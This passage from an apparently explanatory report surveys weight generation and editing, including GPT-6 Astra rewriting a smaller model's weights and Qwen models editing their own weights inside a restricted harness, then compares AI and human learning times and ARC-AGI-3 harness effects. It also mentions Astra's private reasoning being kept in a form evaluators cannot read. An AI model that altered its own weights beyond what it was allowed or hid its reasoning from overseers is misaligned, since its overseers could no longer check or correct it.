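The skills described so far all come from someone training on the task. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can produce an adapter for a task that nobody has trained on. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers hypernetworks among other ways of generating weights.

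In *Text-to-LoRA* (2025), Rujikorn Charakorn and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI built a hypernetwork for language models. They first trained it on several hundred tasks, each with written descriptions. Given a description of a new task, such as "answer primary-school science questions", it generates the two thin matrices for every layer in one pass, without any training of the recipient model.

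The researchers tested the generated adapters on ten benchmarks that were not among the training tasks. The adapters raised the average score of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights from about 56% to about 68%. But a single ordinary adapter trained on all the training tasks reached about 66% on the same benchmarks. Most of the gain seems to come from general practice at answering test questions, and only a percentage point or two from fitting the adapter to the description. Adapters trained on a benchmark's own examples still did better than generated ones.

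*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), also from Sakana AI, generates an adapter from a document instead of a description, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the context window. The method found a planted piece of information with near-perfect accuracy in texts more than four times as long as the model's window. On realistic questions, with limited computing, it did better than ordinary distillation of the document into the weights, and each update took much less time and memory. It installs what a text contains, so it is closer to adding facts than to teaching a procedure.

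*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system for small jobs that are hard to write as rules, such as noticing the important lines in a computer's log. A compiler model with 4 billion weights turns a plain-language description of the job into a small set of weights. The model that then does the job has only 0.6 billion weights, small enough to run on the customer's own computer.

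### GPT-6 Astra edits a smaller model

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, describing how GPT-6 Astra changed another language model's weights without gradient descent. That model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has about 870 million weights and can reason at length before it answers. Before the change, it got stuck repeating the same reasoning in this mode, and 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, hit the limit of 32,768 tokens.

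Astra could read and rewrite Qwen's weights in a Python workspace and run the model up to 50 times on practice problems. It traced the repetition to one direction in Qwen's internal numbers. Layers 15 and 19 were both adding to that direction, so Astra changed 131,072 weights in those layers, about 0.016% of the total. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. The results in the table come from IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report.

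| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers that hit the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, examined the released model to see what Astra had done. In each layer, it changed how 64 units write their results into the model's internal numbers:

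$$W' = W - 6\,u\,u^{T} W$$

Here W holds the weights through which those units write, and u is the repetition direction, a vector of length 1. If a unit added (3, 4) to the internal numbers before the edit and u is (1, 0), it adds (3 − 18, 4), or (−15, 4), afterward. The part along u is reversed and five times as large, and the rest is unchanged. Syed found that these units write 40% to 56% more along u when Qwen is looping than when it finishes an answer, so the edit's effect is strongest during looping.

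### Did Qwen get better at mathematics?

Qwen could already solve many of these problems. When Syed switched off the unedited model's long reasoning, it scored 41.0% on MATH-500, so a user could have got most of the improvement by changing that setting.

The MIT researchers' comparison with another model supports this. They had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, and its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Their explanation, according to the Russian news report *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), is that ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra have no single local cause for an edit to remove. In Qwen's case there was such a cause, and removing it let the model use an ability already in its weights.

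The edited model benefits from its long reasoning. In Syed's rerun it scored 52.1% under the MIT settings, 11 points above the unedited model with reasoning off. But it used about 22,000 tokens per answer, and with a limit of 4,096 it would have scored only 6.7%. The MIT settings also penalized tokens the model had already used, which itself discourages repetition. Without that penalty and with the 4,096-token limit, the edit raised the score only from about 15% to 19%. The programmer Pyke, whom Goworek and colleagues cite, likewise found that the gain shrank sharply under other settings.

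Ordinary training can fix much of the same fault by changing very few weights. Syed had Qwen answer practice problems with its reasoning off, kept the correct answers, and used gradient descent to train a few chosen weights on them. Changing just 140 weights raised the score at the 4,096-token limit from 15.4% to 39.0%. Training edits of various sizes took two to nine minutes on one graphics chip, and generating the full set of practice answers took another 58 minutes. Changing 1,398 weights picked at random had almost no effect, so the choice of weights matters in an edit that small. Training about 140,000 weights worked even when they were picked at random. Astra's edit was about that size, so it was less delicate than "0.016% of the weights" suggests.

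Syed then combined Astra's edit with the change from training about 140,000 weights, and the result again depended on the scaling factor. When he added the change at full strength, the model stopped too soon and scored 49.7%, slightly below Astra's edit alone. At half strength it scored 62.2%, the best result. This doesn't prove that either edit taught Qwen any mathematics, since one seems to keep its long reasoning from looping and the other makes it stop once it has finished.

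Other experiments come closer to installing a task. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), leading models edited the weights of weaker models so that these would perform a task without examples in the context window. Such examples normally shift a model's internal numbers in a characteristic way, and in most runs the editor wrote a similar shift into the weights. But the edited models' outputs were no more like the outputs of a model given examples than fine-tuned models' outputs were.

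Completed edits matched fine-tuning, in one case by changing only a few thousand weights. Some of this performance came from the editor's own knowledge, which passed from a stronger model to a weaker one. When the researchers gave an editor a statement of the task and inputs without answers, it supplied the answers itself, and the recipient scored 93% on new items, compared with 94% when the editor was given the answers. But when the editors were limited to the sixteen examples, only the strongest stayed close to fine-tuning, and some runs never finished. The paper concludes that the method "adds legibility, not accuracy", because people can read what the editor wrote into the weights.

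### Writing a network from nothing

The MIT researchers also asked Astra to write whole networks in a single reply, without tools. This seems to be a purer case of installing a skill, because an empty network has no hidden ability to bring out. One network scored 517 on a simplified version of the video game Breakout, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning. That comparison overstates Astra's advantage, since Goworek and colleagues point to a separate study in which better-tuned reinforcement learning reached about 679, though perhaps under different scoring.

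Goworek and colleagues reproduced the result in a three-day sprint, in which Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To test whether Astra had memorised a Breakout network, they asked it for networks to play two invented versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. These networks averaged 515. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could also write working networks, although it often used up its output limit on reasoning before it wrote any weights.

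Astra seems to have designed a strategy and then translated it into network weights. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in its original Breakout network are nonzero. The network computes which column the ball will land in and moves the paddle there, ignoring the bricks. In the replication, Goworek and colleagues gave one of Astra's networks to Astra and Opus 5.5 and asked each to turn it back into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

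The method does much worse when no short program can do the task. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82.0%, and a network of the same design trained in the usual way gets 96.7%. Guessing would get about 10%, so Astra did turn general knowledge of digit shapes into a working, though poor, skill.

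Some of a bookkeeper's work, such as spotting a fraudulent invoice, is more like recognising digits than playing Breakout. The courier rule is easy to write as a program, so there is little reason to put it in the weights.

Several critics thought the original post claimed too much. According to Goworek and colleagues, Matthew Honnibal objected that only three of the experiments described as "native" weight reading relied on raw weights alone. Every language-model experiment also used Python, and Qwen's used test runs as well. Another critic, Maier, described writing networks as compiling a hand-designed program. Fazl Barez of Oxford University told Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably emerged because its training included earlier experiments in which people had done the same thing. The models Astra edited are thousands of times smaller than Astra itself.

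An edit can also repair networks that aren't language models. In another of the MIT experiments, described in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a network drove a simulated car into a ramp and stalled. Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. The network could already drive, so this too looks more like repairing a fault than adding a new skill.

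### A model edits itself

The self-editing experiment removes the stronger helper. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes access to their own weights. A session starts with a report on how the model did on practice problems, including how many answers ran out of tokens. At each turn, the model can do one of three things:

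- run Python code that reads or changes the weights,
- answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both,
- look at its own internal numbers while it processes a text.

The model can run itself up to 20 times and run code up to 200 times. The software blocks gradients, optimisers and changes to the first and last parts of the network. The edited and original versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds, so that fewer of the differences between them are due to luck.

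In one early session, the 27-billion-weight model read that 80.5% of its answers hit a 4,096-token limit but that 96% of those it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it failed to stop in time. It compared its internal numbers on finished and unfinished answers and tried removing the difference in a late layer, but this made performance worse. It then removed 5% of layer 8's output along the direction it had found. The formula is the same as for Astra's edit of Qwen, with 0.05 in place of 6. On 490 problems new to the model, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a gain that barely passed the researchers' test for statistical significance.

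The larger gains came after Fan and colleagues added an outside check, which showed the model how it performed on a reserved set of practice problems before it decided whether to submit or withdraw an edit. In the first eight sessions with this check, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. One edit added 0.5 points, which could be chance, and another added 4.0. The best raised accuracy on the 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

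Each of the eight sessions began from the original weights, as The Rio Times points out, so the 6.6 points are the gain from one good edit. The researchers write that the model in use "only gets better" over the sessions, but the experiment did not test whether an edited model can improve itself again.

The best edit was also very simple. Many of the model's layers keep a running summary of the text so far, and in each of these layers the model added 0.5 to a setting that helps determine how fast the summary fades. Fewer of its answers then ran out of tokens. In one example, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times without answering, and the edited one solved the problem. As with Astra's edit of the smaller Qwen model, the most likely explanation is that the edit removed an obstacle without teaching the model any mathematics. To show that an edit had added a skill, researchers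 would need problems that the original model fails even when it has enough tokens and finishes its answer.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues deliberately damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong random noise. The copy then solved none of the test problems. They had the undamaged model repair it, telling it only that some values were corrupt. After several wrong guesses, the undamaged model found that the largest weight in the damaged matrix was 1,397 times the typical one, while no other matrix it checked had a ratio above about 162. It capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The copy's accuracy on 200 unseen problems rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

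The repair also worked on six sets of image problems, where the copy regained 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy, though the model had tested the repair only on text. This makes sense if the repair removed a general fault instead of teaching the copy mathematics. The model was better at diagnosing the damage than at repairing it. When the researchers applied only its change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so its unnecessary changes to the other 19 matrices had lowered accuracy by 22 points. A vendor with a backup could have recovered everything by restoring the original weights.

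The smaller models failed at both tasks. Most of the code that the 2-billion-weight model wrote didn't run, and it made no edits. The 4- and 9-billion-weight models added random noise to their own weights. The 4-billion-weight model's score dropped to zero in its own tests, but it kept adding edits, then withdrew them all at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that lowered its score on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero.

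Fan and colleagues describe self-editing as an ability that emerges with scale, but they tested only one family of models and gave each smaller size a single session on its own weights. The 27-billion-weight model also failed to improve itself under the smaller models' 16,384-token limit, where each test was slow and it withdrew its edit. It made its first successful edit only after the researchers lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens, which gave it time for more tests. The clearest difference between the sizes is that the largest model dropped edits that failed its tests, while the 4- and 9-billion-weight models kept adding or submitting theirs.

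## How do AI and human learning times compare?

The accounts department can copy a courier adapter in about a quarter of a second, while an English speaker needs a 2,200-hour course to learn Japanese. The first figure is the time to copy a finished skill and the second is the time to acquire one, so they don't show that the AI system learns millions of times faster.

The assistant can use the skill as soon as the adapter loads, whereas someone who buys the manual still has to study it. A fair comparison therefore has to count both what the first learner needs to gain the skill and what it takes to give it to everyone else.

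### Words heard and words read

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by age 13, according to an estimate cited in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). Language models are usually trained on a thousand to ten thousand times more, according to the same paper. The largest models now train on far more than that. DeepSeek trained its biggest 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is roughly 25 trillion words, and a child hearing 7 million words a year would take about 3.5 million years to hear that many.

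This ratio overstates the child's advantage, because the model also learns programming, many languages and far more facts than any child knows. The BabyLM challenge allows a closer comparison. Since 2023 its organisers have invited researchers to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, roughly what a child hears.

One of the main tests uses 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The invoices are late" and "The invoices is late". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results and reports that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and their combined answers score 96%.

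The gap is wider for rarer kinds of sentence. To turn "The clerk who is late has called" into a question, an English speaker moves "has" to the front. A learner that moved the first auxiliary verb instead would produce "Is the clerk who late has called?" Small models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not reliably learn the correct rule. On a test of such constructions, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which children process grammar like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. Warstadt and colleagues' yearly figures imply only 10 to 35 million by that age.

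The models also have the advantage of rereading, which the word limit doesn't count. The current rules let them go through their text about ten times, so a model with 100 million words may read a billion. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) point out in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that children don't hear everything repeatedly, although they may learn again from memories.

Children can see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak. This might explain how efficiently they learn, but attempts to give models the same help have done little so far. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained with images beat the organisers' baseline models, and that no entry trained by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries. Bazin and colleagues found that replacing encyclopedia text with speech addressed to children had no consistent effect,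 and concluded that children and language models learn in different ways.

Models trained on less data aren't always worse. The winners of the first BabyLM challenge, trained on at most 100 million words, beat Llama 2, trained on trillions, on the challenge's own tests. Those tests cover grammar and fairly simple language tasks, so the result doesn't show that 100 million words would be enough to train a useful accounts assistant.

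### Hours of play

Video games allow a more direct comparison, because people and AI systems can play the same game. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published DQN, a system that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen images. It trained on 200 million frames of each game, which *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts to 38.5 days of continuous play. The professional tester whose scores DeepMind used for comparison had practised each game for about two hours.

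For several years, developers improved results mainly by giving AI systems more experience. DeepMind's Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, about 41 years of play, to beat the human score in all 57 standard Atari games. A later system, described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), did so with 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play.

An AI system can complete years of play in far less time, because a computer can run many copies of a game faster than a person could play it. DQN trained for 9.5 days. According to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), MuZero, a later DeepMind system, processed 20 billion frames, or over ten years of play, in 12 hours. MuZero therefore used a hundred times as much experience as DQN in much less time.

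Other researchers limited the experience to two hours. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, introduced EfficientZero, which learns to predict what will happen in a game and uses the predictions to compare possible moves. They measured its results on this scale:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

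After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, EfficientZero had a median score of 109%, on a scale where random play gets 0% and matching the human score gets 100%. DQN's median was 96% with 500 times as much experience.

An average can hide large differences between games. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for two hours per game and reported a mean score of 182% but a median of 77%, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 points, a person 30.5 and their agent 236.5, or 815%. In Seaquest, where a person scores about 42,000 points, the agent reached only 3%. It beat the human score in 12 of the 26 games. The median is lower than EfficientZero's, but Peng and colleagues left out methods that, like EfficientZero, search through possible moves, so the difference doesn't mean that the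 field has got worse.

These agents also do far more than two hours of practice. Peng and colleagues' agent learns its behaviour entirely from play that it simulates using its own predictions of the game. The two hours include only its play in the real game. People also think about a game between attempts, but nobody has a good way to count those hours.

The games in these experiments stay the same from year to year, so researchers can design agents around them. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, instead tests how well a system learns unfamiliar games without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. The best AI score at release was about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's tools for managing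 the context window.

This large change in six months weakens any claim that AI systems can't learn a new game efficiently. The 37-point difference between the harnesses also suggests that keeping track of earlier attempts matters a lot. But Astra had all its previous training to draw on, which may have included many similar puzzles.

### What people know before they start

People don't start from nothing either. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech a child hears fits countless possible grammars, and that children settle on the right one because they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Some researchers reply that he is wrong because language models learn grammar without those constraints. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because models trained on only as many words as a child hears still do worse than people. They add that this doesn't prove Chomsky right.

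Evolution may also have shaped how people learn. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes an AI design with a controller that sets when the system watches, when it experiments and what it pays attention to. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, a process like evolution would tune the controller over millions of simulated lifetimes, and each agent would then learn within its own lifetime. If human learning has a similar history, a comparison that starts at birth leaves out much of the process that produced it.

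The size of the human genome limits how much knowledge evolution can pass on. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes, and some of that is for parts of the body other than the brain.

Schooling gives people a further head start. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton said school accounts for a tiny fraction of what people learn, since nobody teaches them how to see or which muscles to move. One of the hosts replied that school lets people absorb thousands of years of accumulated knowledge much faster than they could through experience. Both points can be true, since a clerk learned to see without lessons but probably didn't work out double-entry bookkeeping alone.

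It makes sense to compare a deployed model, which is already pre-trained, with an educated adult starting a new job. How their learning times compare depends on how the model learns. Using notes or in-context learning, the assistant can learn the courier rule from a single correction, as a clerk would. Learning by changing the weights usually takes much more experience. Dong and colleagues' smallest model still lost most of its Frozen Lake games after training on over a thousand game records, while an adult could probably work out the rules in a few attempts.

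### A thousand learners

Copying changes the comparison when many learners need the same skill. If each person needs H hours, teaching N people takes N × H hours of study. If the first AI system needs L hours and each copy costs another c hours, the total is

$$L + N \times c$$

A thousand people taking a 2,200-hour language course would study for 2.2 million hours in all. The table shows possible totals for a thousand copies of an AI system, using invented values for L and c.

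| First system's learning (L) | Cost per copy (c) | Total for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 hours | 1 minute | 2,217 hours |
| 2,200 hours | 10 hours | 12,200 hours |
| 220,000 hours | 1 minute | 220,017 hours |

Even if the first AI system to learn a skill needs a hundred times as long as a person, sharing the result with a thousand users saves about 90% of the hours needed to teach each of them. With fewer than 100 users, teaching the people would take fewer hours. This comparison counts only learning time, and an hour on thousands of chips costs far more than an hour of a student's time.

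The value of c can be much higher than the time needed to copy a file, because someone may need to test or adjust the skill in each new setting. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that watches a screen through a camera and plays Atari games with a real joystick. When they transferred skills learned on one robot to another, they found that even small differences between learning and use could make performance significantly worse. An accounts assistant can have the same problem when a sister company's invoices have a slightly different layout.

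Copying saves more effort than calendar time. With enough teachers and classrooms, the thousand students could all study at once and finish in 88 weeks. If the first AI system also took 88 weeks to learn, its thousand copies would be ready at about the same time as the students. Copying saves much more time after that, because one more student would need another 88 weeks, while one more copy would take a minute. Sutton expects people to copy a trained robot and let the copy keep learning, instead of training each robot from scratch.

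### Pooling what copies learn

Copies can also share the work of learning. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that this gives digital systems a major advantage over people. Suppose a thousand copies of a model start with identical weights and each trains on different material. Each copy calculates how its weights should change, and all of them apply the average change, so every copy learns from all the material. People have to share knowledge through sentences, which carry little information, and each listener has to learn from them.

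The mathematics supports him when the copies share after every step. If ℓᵢ is the loss of copy i on its own material, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial w}$$

The left side is the slope for a single model training on all the material, and the right side is the average of the copies' slopes. The two are equal, so dividing the material among copies and averaging their slopes loses nothing. Developers already train large models this way, by giving each chip part of the data and combining the results at every step.

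The equation no longer applies once the copies learn separately for a while, because each copy then computes its slope at different weights. In the two-weight network, adding together the changes two copies had made by the end of their separate training produced a network that got both tasks wrong. If the copies had averaged their changes after every small step, they would have reached weights that solve both tasks.

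Real models also lose accuracy when developers merge separately trained skills, and they lose more as the number of skills grows. Hinton's argument is therefore stronger for copies that stay in constant contact, as they do in a data centre, than for a thousand assistants that learn from different customers for a month before developers merge their weights.

Developers have other ways to combine what separate systems learn. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, then used them as teachers to train a single model by on-policy distillation. This takes extra training, but the specialists' weight changes can't interfere with one another because DeepSeek never adds them together. Cursor's pooled updates also let every user benefit from the others' experience.

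Pooling is less helpful when users want different things. If one department codes courier invoices as marketing and another codes them as freight, a shared update pulls the same weights in opposite directions and may suit neither. Khurram Javed, who founded a company with Sutton to build systems that learn continually, objected to Cursor's method for this reason. He wants to teach his own version of a model something specific without competing with 100,000 other users.

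The size of a weight update also exaggerates how much the copies have learned. A full update to an 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes, which would take about 400 years to communicate at the human rate of ten bits a second. But the pass-or-fail scores from a thousand monthly closes contain at most 1,000 bits, which would take less than two minutes at that rate. One sentence is enough to teach a person or a model a simple lesson like the courier rule.

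### Comparing the stages

The table gives rough times for each stage of learning. Those for new releases are the least certain, because developers rarely publish their schedules.

| Stage | Person | Agent that keeps notes | Model trained further after release | New model release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering experience | 600 to 2,200 class hours for a language | As little as one correction | From 100 conversations to billions of tokens | Trillions of tokens, mostly from existing text |
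| Making the update | During study and for hours to years afterwards | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Weeks to months |
| Testing | Exams, then supervised work | Often none | Up to a few hours in Cursor's cycle | Days to months |
| Distribution | No copying, so each person has to learn | Seconds, even to a different model | Less than a second for an adapter | Minutes to hours per machine |
| Practice | Months to years | Real cases, rereading the notes each time | Real cases, which can supply the next update | Real cases, after customers retrain their adapters |

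Faster computers can shorten the update, the copying and some of the testing, but not the wait for a real event. If the accounts assistant learns from each monthly close and an update takes five hours, a full cycle takes 30 days and five hours, or 725 hours. An instant update would shorten the cycle by only 0.7%. Running more copies of the assistant wouldn't reveal any sooner whether an auditor will reject the accounts next year.

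Machines that act in the physical world have the same problem. Javed and colleagues' robot learned six Atari games, with four or five runs per game. Each run took five to six hours, for a total of about 145 hours. More robots could have done the runs in parallel, but none could have played faster than the game ran on the screen. MuZero, by contrast, got its ten years of play in 12 hours because its games existed only as software.

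Simulation can replace some of the waiting if it is accurate enough. In the podcast, the interviewer pointed out that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to build those simulators and keep correcting them when they differ from the real world. He and Sutton want systems to learn and correct their own simulators from experience, which still requires some contact with the real world. An accounting vendor could generate a year of invoices in an afternoon, including the auditor's objections, but it would have to guess those objections. To learn the real ones, the system would have to wait for the audit, just as long as a human clerk does.

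## How far can a system's capabilities change after deployment?

Suppose the accounts assistant codes 80% of invoices correctly in January and 95% in June. The vendor may have changed a setting that helps the assistant use bookkeeping knowledge already in its weights. It may have added narrow knowledge that the weights lacked, such as this department's rules for its suppliers. Or it may have raised the assistant's general ability, in which case the assistant should also do better at payroll, contract law and other work it never practised. Any of these changes could produce the same 15-point gain, but they have different limits. Making better use of existing knowledge stops helping once the model uses all of it, and each narrow addition needs its own data. A rise in general ability would make every later task easier, including learning.

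To find out whether a change drew out an ability or added one, researchers can give the unchanged system more attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Such a model already has some ability to solve the problem, so an update that makes it succeed every time has mainly made it more reliable. Counting successes over many attempts doesn't reveal ability when a lucky guess counts as success, as in a multiple-choice exam. Testing for a rise in general ability requires tasks unlike anything the system has been given since its release.

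### One model, two harnesses

The clearest case of drawing out an ability a model already has comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. The weights were the same, but the harnesses differed in what Astra could carry over from one move to the next.

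Astra reasons privately before it chooses a move. With the standard harness, it has to decide what it will need later and write that in visible notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning between moves and turned on compaction. Sol also wrote only a sixth as many tokens. The official harness, as of July, discarded the reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again before each move and eventually lost its record of the early moves. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it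 sells the interface with these settings, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra point to the same conclusion.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098. With the standard harness, low reasoning effort oddly did worse than none. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in the notes, which the harness keeps.

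If these games were new to Astra, its weights can't have contained their rules. The weights held an ability to work out rules by experimenting, which requires a memory of earlier experiments. Astra kept notes on where objects were and what it planned to do, in a shorthand it made up for each game.

Astra also learned from little experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which office work often lacks. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a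 person.

Comparisons between models are misleading when the harness changes too. Many news reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of the open-source toolkit Strands Agents, reports an even larger effect from changing the harness. Claude Opus 5, which had an official score of 30.16%, reportedly reached 99.95% with the Strands harness. That score is self-reported, and is comparable with the official one only if both runs used the same games.

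ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to treat every company's model alike, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to manage with that harness. OpenAI prefers tests that use the settings in its products. The higher score is more useful for judging how far a deployed system can improve, since a customer can change the harness at any time without changing the model.

### How much training is a better harness worth?

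A 37-point gain on games is hard to compare with, say, a 10-point gain in programming. Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common scale in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). Their compute-equivalent gain is the number of times more computing the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Let S(C) be the score of an ordinary model trained with an amount of computing C. If an improvement raises the score of a model trained with C₀ to s, then

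$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C_0}, \quad \text{where } S(C') = s$$

Suppose the accounts assistant's score rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, gaining 10 points for each tenfold increase. A better harness that adds 7 points then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^0.7, or about 5.

Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate how much extra training computing would match the gains from tool use, better prompts, software that organises a model's work, choosing the best of several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computing, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The researchers ran no new experiments, and their estimates cover models from 2023 and earlier, so the figures are not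 a guide to today's systems.

Newer results show large gains from changes outside the weights, but these are gains in raw scores. Sol's score on the public games almost tripled, Astra's rose by 37 points, and expert-written skills raised the pass rate in Li and colleagues' tests by about 17 points. Converting Astra's gain into an equivalent increase in training compute would require models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, but ARC Prize varied only how much one model reasoned. Astra's score is also so close to the maximum that an even better harness could barely raise it.

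A one-line note can give a model local knowledge that no amount of general training text would, such as the rule that a particular department codes courier invoices as marketing. The gain from such a note therefore can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of training compute.

### Adding something narrow

Experiments with invented facts give the clearest evidence that a system can gain something its weights lacked. Zheng and colleagues' model answered questions about events the researchers had made up for the 2030s, which can't have been in its original training data. Evidence for new skills is weaker. Dong and colleagues' smallest model got better at the game Frozen Lake, but its original training data may have included descriptions of such games. Most of the weight edits that raised mathematics scores seem to have removed faults that kept models from using an ability they already had.

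An added ability can also be a piece of software. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find a route, then others for combat and to predict the patrols. Another program checked the predictions against what happened. If the harness saved these programs, a later copy of Astra could use them without working out the maze again, though they would be of little use in a different game.

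Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers, argues that the cost of continual learning rises with the range of things a model has to remember, so continual learning and specialisation go together. The company has a commercial interest in specialised models, but the experiments on nearly full models support the general point.

### Is there evidence of general improvement?

The large gains in general ability so far have come from new releases. With the official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. A company that switched from GPT-5.5 to Astra got a far more capable system, but the copies of GPT-5.5 it had been using learned nothing.

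A deployed system that raised its own general ability would do better even at work unrelated to its experience. To keep improving, it would also have to build each round of learning on the last. In the bank experiment, Mistral Large showed little sign of becoming better at banking in general, let alone at other work. The Qwen model that edited its own weights started every session from its original weights. Few experiments have run long enough, or tested widely enough, to detect a general improvement, so the lack of evidence for one is only weak evidence that it can't happen.

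According to The Rio Times, Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society in a 1947 lecture that a machine altering its own instructions would have a mechanism for learning, but added that this "of course does not get us very far."

### Does general AI require learning on the job?

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel became a leading voice for the view that AI systems are held back by their inability to keep learning after deployment. In June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that developers wouldn't solve within a few years, according to Transformer. That December, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he predicted AGI within a decade or two. He attributed AI's limited role in the economy to missing abilities, rejecting the common explanation that companies are slow to adopt new technology.

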